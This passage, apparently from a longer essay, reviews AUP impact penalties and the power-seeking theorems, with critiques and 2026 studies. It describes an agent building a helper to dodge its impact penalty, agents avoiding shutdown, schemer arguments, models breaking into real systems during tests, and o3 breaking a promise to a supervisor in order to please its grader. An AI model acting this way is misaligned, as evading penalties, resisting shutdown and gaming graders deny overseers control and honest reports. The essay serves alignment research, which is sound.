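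An agent can still do this when the penalty covers ability at its own goal, by using a timing trick that a LessWrong user called Ofer first pointed out and Armstrong then spelled out. Such a penalty seems to rule this out because a helper that keeps the agent from achieving its goal defeats the purpose of building one. Armstrong imagined a helper that, if finished on schedule, restrains the agent for one turn and then pursues the goal. If finished a turn late, it pursues the goal immediately. One turn is lost either way, so the agent's prospects are the same whether it keeps building or pauses, and the comparison with doing nothing shows no gain in power. Once the helper exists, it can also cancel later penalties.

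Turner largely accepted that an agent can undermine AUP if it can restrict its own future actions. He replied that people had repeatedly declared AUP doomed over problems that turned out to be fixable design choices, so he would be surprised if this one proved insurmountable. He conceded, though, that none of his other improvements had fixed it. His earlier fixes are not very reassuring about superhuman agents, because each came after a person had noticed the loophole, and an agent smarter than its designers might find one that nobody had noticed.

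### The doubts, from 2019 to 2024

Some of Turner's backers were sceptical early on. In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 grant report, Oliver Habryka recommended giving Turner $30,000, but wrote that work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment. He admired how Turner had taught himself the field and sought criticism early. On the research itself, he relied on the judgement of people he trusted, who were excited about it.

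Turner responded in April 2019 by asking LessWrong readers for their best reasons for pessimism, and spent five minutes listing his own. He also quoted a concern from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Christiano expected things to go wrong gradually, as AI made the world change faster than people could follow, and asked in what sense that outcome involves more impact than the ones people want. This is a serious problem for AUP, which limits what one agent does and barely addresses many agents that together leave people behind.

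Among those who answered, Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, disliked giving people a slider with "safety" at one end and "capability" at the other. He also worried that an agent optimising hard against a slightly wrong penalty would find the nearest plan the penalty failed to block. Shah doubted that a measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an AI do useful work. Krakovna worried that random goals in the real world would mostly concern things like the positions of air molecules. Turner thought many critics misread AUP as a measure of change in the world, but he blamed his own explanations.

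In February 2020, the same week he published the superhuman version, Turner wrote that he was not that excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. Competition would tempt developers to cut corners, and the first one to set the penalty too low could ruin things for everyone. He valued the research mainly as "deconfusion", a way to help people think clearly about impact and power. So his later verdict was less of a reversal than it might seem.

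On AXRP in 2021, he described the penalty as a knob that sets how much impact an AI may have. Even if the knob worked perfectly, he expected somebody to turn it too far. In the paperclip example, that would be a company lowering λ past 0.06 because a rival's AI is getting more done. He added that AUP does not address inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the goal its designers specified. If it doesn't, a penalty written into the reward gives little protection. He also thought that a sufficiently capable AUP agent should not count as corrigible, although some versions of AUP would make the agent easier to switch off. The *impact regularization* index page on his website lists 22 items, the last from June 2021.

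In his 2022 retrospective, Turner called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment", though he still found it cool that preserving one random objective had produced cautious behaviour. He said he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking far earlier. He blamed his taste for comfortable problems with clear boundaries, where proving another theorem felt good. He had also worried about looking smart, winning arguments and being safe from criticism, and had deferred too much to high-status people. In 2019, Daniel Filan had suggested he draw up an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem, but Turner put it off, telling himself he needed to read more first.

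He also noticed that a new line of research had made him more hopeful about alignment and more pessimistic about AUP, without giving him any specific new objection to AUP. He suspected that he had clung to the older ideas because he hadn't wanted to admit how little hope he had. The word "pointless" therefore adds little to the technical case against AUP, which rests on the objections from 2019 to 2021. Krakovna, who had worked on impact measures for as long as he had, agreed in reply that they were not very useful for alignment apart from deconfusion, and said that she had moved on too.

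Turner gave a different reason in October 2024. He had expected advanced AI to come later, through robotics and reinforcement learning, but it had come through systems that learned language and human concepts. He argued that a robot built on a language model would be unlikely to take a request to clean the room as permission to smash the vases, though it might smash one by accident. The old examples now seemed quaint to him. He thought AUP might one day help train AI agents to check with people before taking drastic actions, but that simply asking the agents to check might be enough.

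The behavior of agents in 2026 gives some reason to think this worry is still relevant, since a good grasp of language and human concepts evidently does not stop an agent from doing damage while pursuing its goal. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined models that had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulated. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

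*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises AUP by replacing attainable utilities with arbitrary scoring functions, and adjusts λ while the system runs instead of fixing it in advance. This gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It would help with choosing λ where mistakes are frequent and survivable, but a guarantee on a long-run rate offers little reassurance about a takeover, which would only have to happen once.

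## The power-seeking theorems and the case against relying on them

The conjecture and the penalty both depend on the idea that agents with very different goals tend to want power. Turner thought he could prove a version of this. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues developed what they called the first formal theory of the statistical tendencies of optimal policies. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted a much-changed version of the paper in 2021.

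### What the theorems prove

The formula for power averages attainable utility over many goals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s)=(1-\gamma)\;\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[\frac{V^*_R(s)-R(s)}{\gamma}\right]$$

Here 𝒟 is a distribution over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already at *s* and can't change the reward there. Dividing by γ gives the next step's reward full weight, and multiplying by 1 − γ turns the discounted total into something like an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

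Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room that leads to three places, in any of which it can stay forever. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent gets the same reward at every step, so its POWER is the average of one such number, 1/2. From the room, it can choose the place with the highest reward, so its POWER is the average of the highest of three such numbers, 3/4.

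Suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Shutdown is worth 0.9, and the three places in the room are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, so the agent shuts down. But if the 0.9 is swapped with any of the other three numbers, the agent enters the room. The largest number is in the room in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four states, or three quarters of them.

When Turner and his co-authors say that "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, they are counting permutations. They take any reward function and consider every way of permuting its rewards among the states. They proved that, under certain conditions, at least as many of these permutations favour the option with more possible futures as favour the alternative, whichever reward function one starts with. The theorem therefore doesn't require a guess about which goals are likely. But it counts every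 permutation equally, and they acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others.

The main condition is a symmetry. After some states swap labels, the futures available through one option must include a copy of those available through the other. Shutdown easily meets this condition because it has a single future, which can be matched with staying in any one of the three places. In the video game Pac-Man, a player killed by a ghost can reach only the "game over" screen, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour surviving, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

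A commenter on LessWrong questioned how often the symmetry holds, because if a ghost moves at random, no policy can guarantee a particular final screen, and so none of the survivor's futures is an exact copy of the certain future that follows death. The paper says that irregular randomness can make the condition hard to satisfy. The commenter also described a car on a one-way street with five stopping places, the last of which is equivalent to shutdown. The car keeps the most options open by staying at the first place, yet four fifths of permutations favour driving on, because the best place is probably further ahead. Turner replied that the theorem doesn't cover this choice, since the futures open to a car that drives on are also open to one that waits. He added that most optimal policies still stop before the last place, and agreed that the paper should have explained the condition better.

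The same commenter complained that the title could suggest that the paper proves a core argument for existential risk from AI. Turner answered that his claims were hedged more carefully than those in most other work he could recall. The paper says that it covers only optimal policies in finite MDPs, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that most real tasks hide part of the environment from the agent. Turner and colleagues also wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjectured that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and said they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. This is a large gap for the Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture, which is about people losing control, because the theorems model only one agent.

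### Extending the theorems beyond optimal policies

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. They asked only whether changing the inputs to a decision procedure can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In one of their examples, a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man into the ghost only if the number is 1. The procedure doesn't maximise anything, but five of its six settings keep Pac-Man alive. A procedure that always chooses the ghost can't be redirected, so their theorem doesn't apply to it.

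They also quantified "most". If each setting that leads to shutdown can be turned into *n* different settings that avoid it, without overlap, then at least *n* times as many settings avoid shutdown as lead to it. In the room example, *n* is 3, so the ratio is 18 to 6. The 2021 theorems guaranteed only that avoiding shutdown would be at least as common as choosing it.

Turner and Tadepalli expected better training methods to be easier to redirect. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the older algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere makes no difference. An algorithm that explores the whole level can learn to fetch whichever item has the highest reward, which for most reward settings means leaving the first room. They said explicitly that they were speculating when they extended this to real-world AI, and they assumed that different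 rewards would train different internal goals into an agent.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered the many goals compatible with an agent's behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent rewarded for reaching a coin at the end of each level may learn to seek the coin or the end of the level. Suppose the agent then enters a situation from which it can't get back to any state it visited in training. Training has not constrained how much it values the new states, so permuting those values gives other goals that are also compatible with training. If *n* of the states it could keep returning to can each beat shutdown after swapping rewards with it, at least *n*/(*n*+1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. In the room example, this fraction is again three quarters for any γ above 1/2.

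This brings the theorem much closer to trained AI, but Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions. They assume finitely many states and actions, rewards that are never negative, a high enough γ and a complete break between the training states and the new ones. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. The result depends most on the random choice. If training favours goals under which the agent accepts shutdown, the three-quarters figure could fall to almost zero even though the proof is correct.

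### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the proofs but denies that they support the usual argument for catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he says that this argument depends on AI systems pursuing some goal so far that humanity permanently loses control. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

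Turner calls one of his objections premise shifting. An AI's tendency to avoid shutdown explains why people might fail to stop it if it was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. POWER doesn't explain this either, because an agent that wants to save the whales also benefits from being well placed to do so. The objection applies only to the inference from the theorems to catastrophe, which he and his co-authors had offered as a conjecture.

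Thorstad's objection about "threat durability" uses the theorems against their intended conclusion. He replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has five lasting states and the room still leads to three, the numbers change as follows:

| Choice | Option | Lasting states | POWER | Permutations in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
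| Original | Shutdown | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Original | Room | 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| With Dreamland | Dreamland | 5 | 5/6 | 5/8 |
| With Dreamland | Room | 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

By the same reasoning, most agents would now go and count sheep. If that prediction is sound, designers can reduce the danger by adding more sheep-counting states. If it is unsound because a sensible agent would value all those states about equally, then counting states was also a poor way to predict that agents would avoid shutdown. A defender could reply that the outside world contains far more possible outcomes than any sandbox, so most agents would still prefer it to a real Dreamland. That weakens the proposed fix, but the result still depends on how finely the modeller divides up the states.

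Thorstad also argues that permutations are "motivationally inert", meaning that they tell us little about what an agent wants or could easily have wanted. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values produces a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more permutations that favour crime. These permutations don't make him more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't give him values at random. This is his most serious objection to Krakovna and Kramar's result, because it targets their assumption of a random choice. It doesn't establish that an AI's training resembles a decent upbringing, and Thorstad's case for that relies partly on the good moral understanding that language models show in conversation.

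### Turner's own objections

Turner had by then found a more basic problem, which he set out in a 2022 post titled *Reward is not the optimization target*. In his early work, the reward function stands for what the agent wants. In policy-gradient training, a common way to train neural networks by reward, it does a different job. After the network takes action *a* in state *s*, the basic update to its weights θ is:

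$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The gradient ∇ is the direction to adjust the weights to make the action more likely, α is the learning rate, and *A* is how much better the result was than expected. If one action has an *A* of 2 and another an *A* of 0.5, the first update is four times as strong, other things being equal. This is why Turner likened reward to a learning rate in his notice on the conjecture. The network's eventual goals, if any, depend on which of its internal processes produced the reinforced actions. The agent in CoinRun, for example, was rewarded for getting coins but learned to head for the end of the level.

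Turner and Tadepalli acknowledged in a footnote that they used "reward function" somewhat loosely to describe a trained agent's goals. The theorems can still apply to an agent that plans towards some internal goal. But someone then has to show that training produces such agents and identify which goals it gives them.

In March 2024, Turner argued that counting possible goals can't settle this either. He was responding to the argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own, because far more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. He compared this with a small experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and almost every function that fits the 992 examples gives wrong answers on the rest. Counting functions would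 therefore lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on new sums, but it learned to add.

Training is much more likely to find some functions than others, so counting functions is a poor guide to which one it will find. In a footnote, Turner called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cited his own two papers on power-seeking. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who defends the argument about scheming, replied that his version had always counted settings of the network's weights rather than functions. Many settings can implement the same function. Turner agreed that it would be better to count settings, but said that nobody understood the space of weights well enough to do it. He was careful to say that the addition example doesn't show that trained AI will be safe. The example removes one reason to expect danger, but experiments are still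 needed to find out whether trained AI will be dangerous.

### How Turner changed his mind

Turner was less sceptical in 2020, when he gave takeover a 75% probability. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, told him in LessWrong comments that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power. Turner compared his theory to a physicist's spherical cow, a simplification to refine later. Ngo replied that this cow had infinite weight, so under the model it would swallow the hill it was supposed to roll down.

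Turner defended his position at the time, arguing that one could at least rule out policies that were obviously worse than an available alternative. He later added a note in which he wrote that Ngo had been "very right" and that he had made a serious error by not listening. He still thought the theorems offered interesting insights into agents that plan with internal goals.

When Krakovna asked Turner in 2022 why he wished he had stopped this work sooner, he asked her to imagine a future in which people credited his theory of power-seeking with solving alignment. That future didn't sound likely to him. Krakovna found it plausible that others could use his formalism to design systems without power-seeking incentives. She added that she had often referred DeepMind researchers to the 2021 paper for an explanation of instrumental convergence, because a formal NeurIPS paper suited them better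 than earlier essays.

Turner was later troubled in part by that persuasive power. In 2024, he wrote that thinking of AI as a reward maximiser had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking. That October, he said he was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis but sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper, because it might be misleading people into using optimal policies to predict what trained AI will do. He regretted this use of the theorems but did not say that any of them was false.

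### Do trained models seek reward after all?

Turner's objection applies less well to systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations for moves that are likely to win, so its search does optimize the score. Turner also limited his 2024 argument. He thought it implausible that developers would get a schemer by enlarging language models and adding a little training on human feedback, but he set aside systems deliberately trained to act autonomously. Developers have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning, so this exception now covers a good deal of frontier AI.

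In the same essay he claimed that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related question in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A model that aims to please its grader (the process that scores its outputs) behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers want, as long as the grader and developers agree. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which they disagree. One copy learned that the grader rewards one behaviour while the developers want the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. The difference between the copies' behaviour measures how far the model follows the grader.

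They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The results appear in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026):

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
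|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The models also increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers on neutral matters of coding style, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measurement correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

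This is good evidence against Turner's "never", at least for models trained since he wrote it. It is compatible with his 2022 claim that reward *need not* become the goal. Højmark and colleagues cite the post in which he made that claim for the point that a model can earn high reward without thinking about reward. Their measure can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

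Not every model trained this way shows the effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can test competing explanations. One possible explanation is the variety of the training. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently diverse training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

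These findings make it more reasonable to describe some trained models as pursuing reward, but they don't justify relying on the counting argument. If developers know that a model pursues its grader's approval, they can ask directly whether resisting shutdown or deceiving people would help it get that approval, without needing to count how many permutations of its goal would favour doing so.
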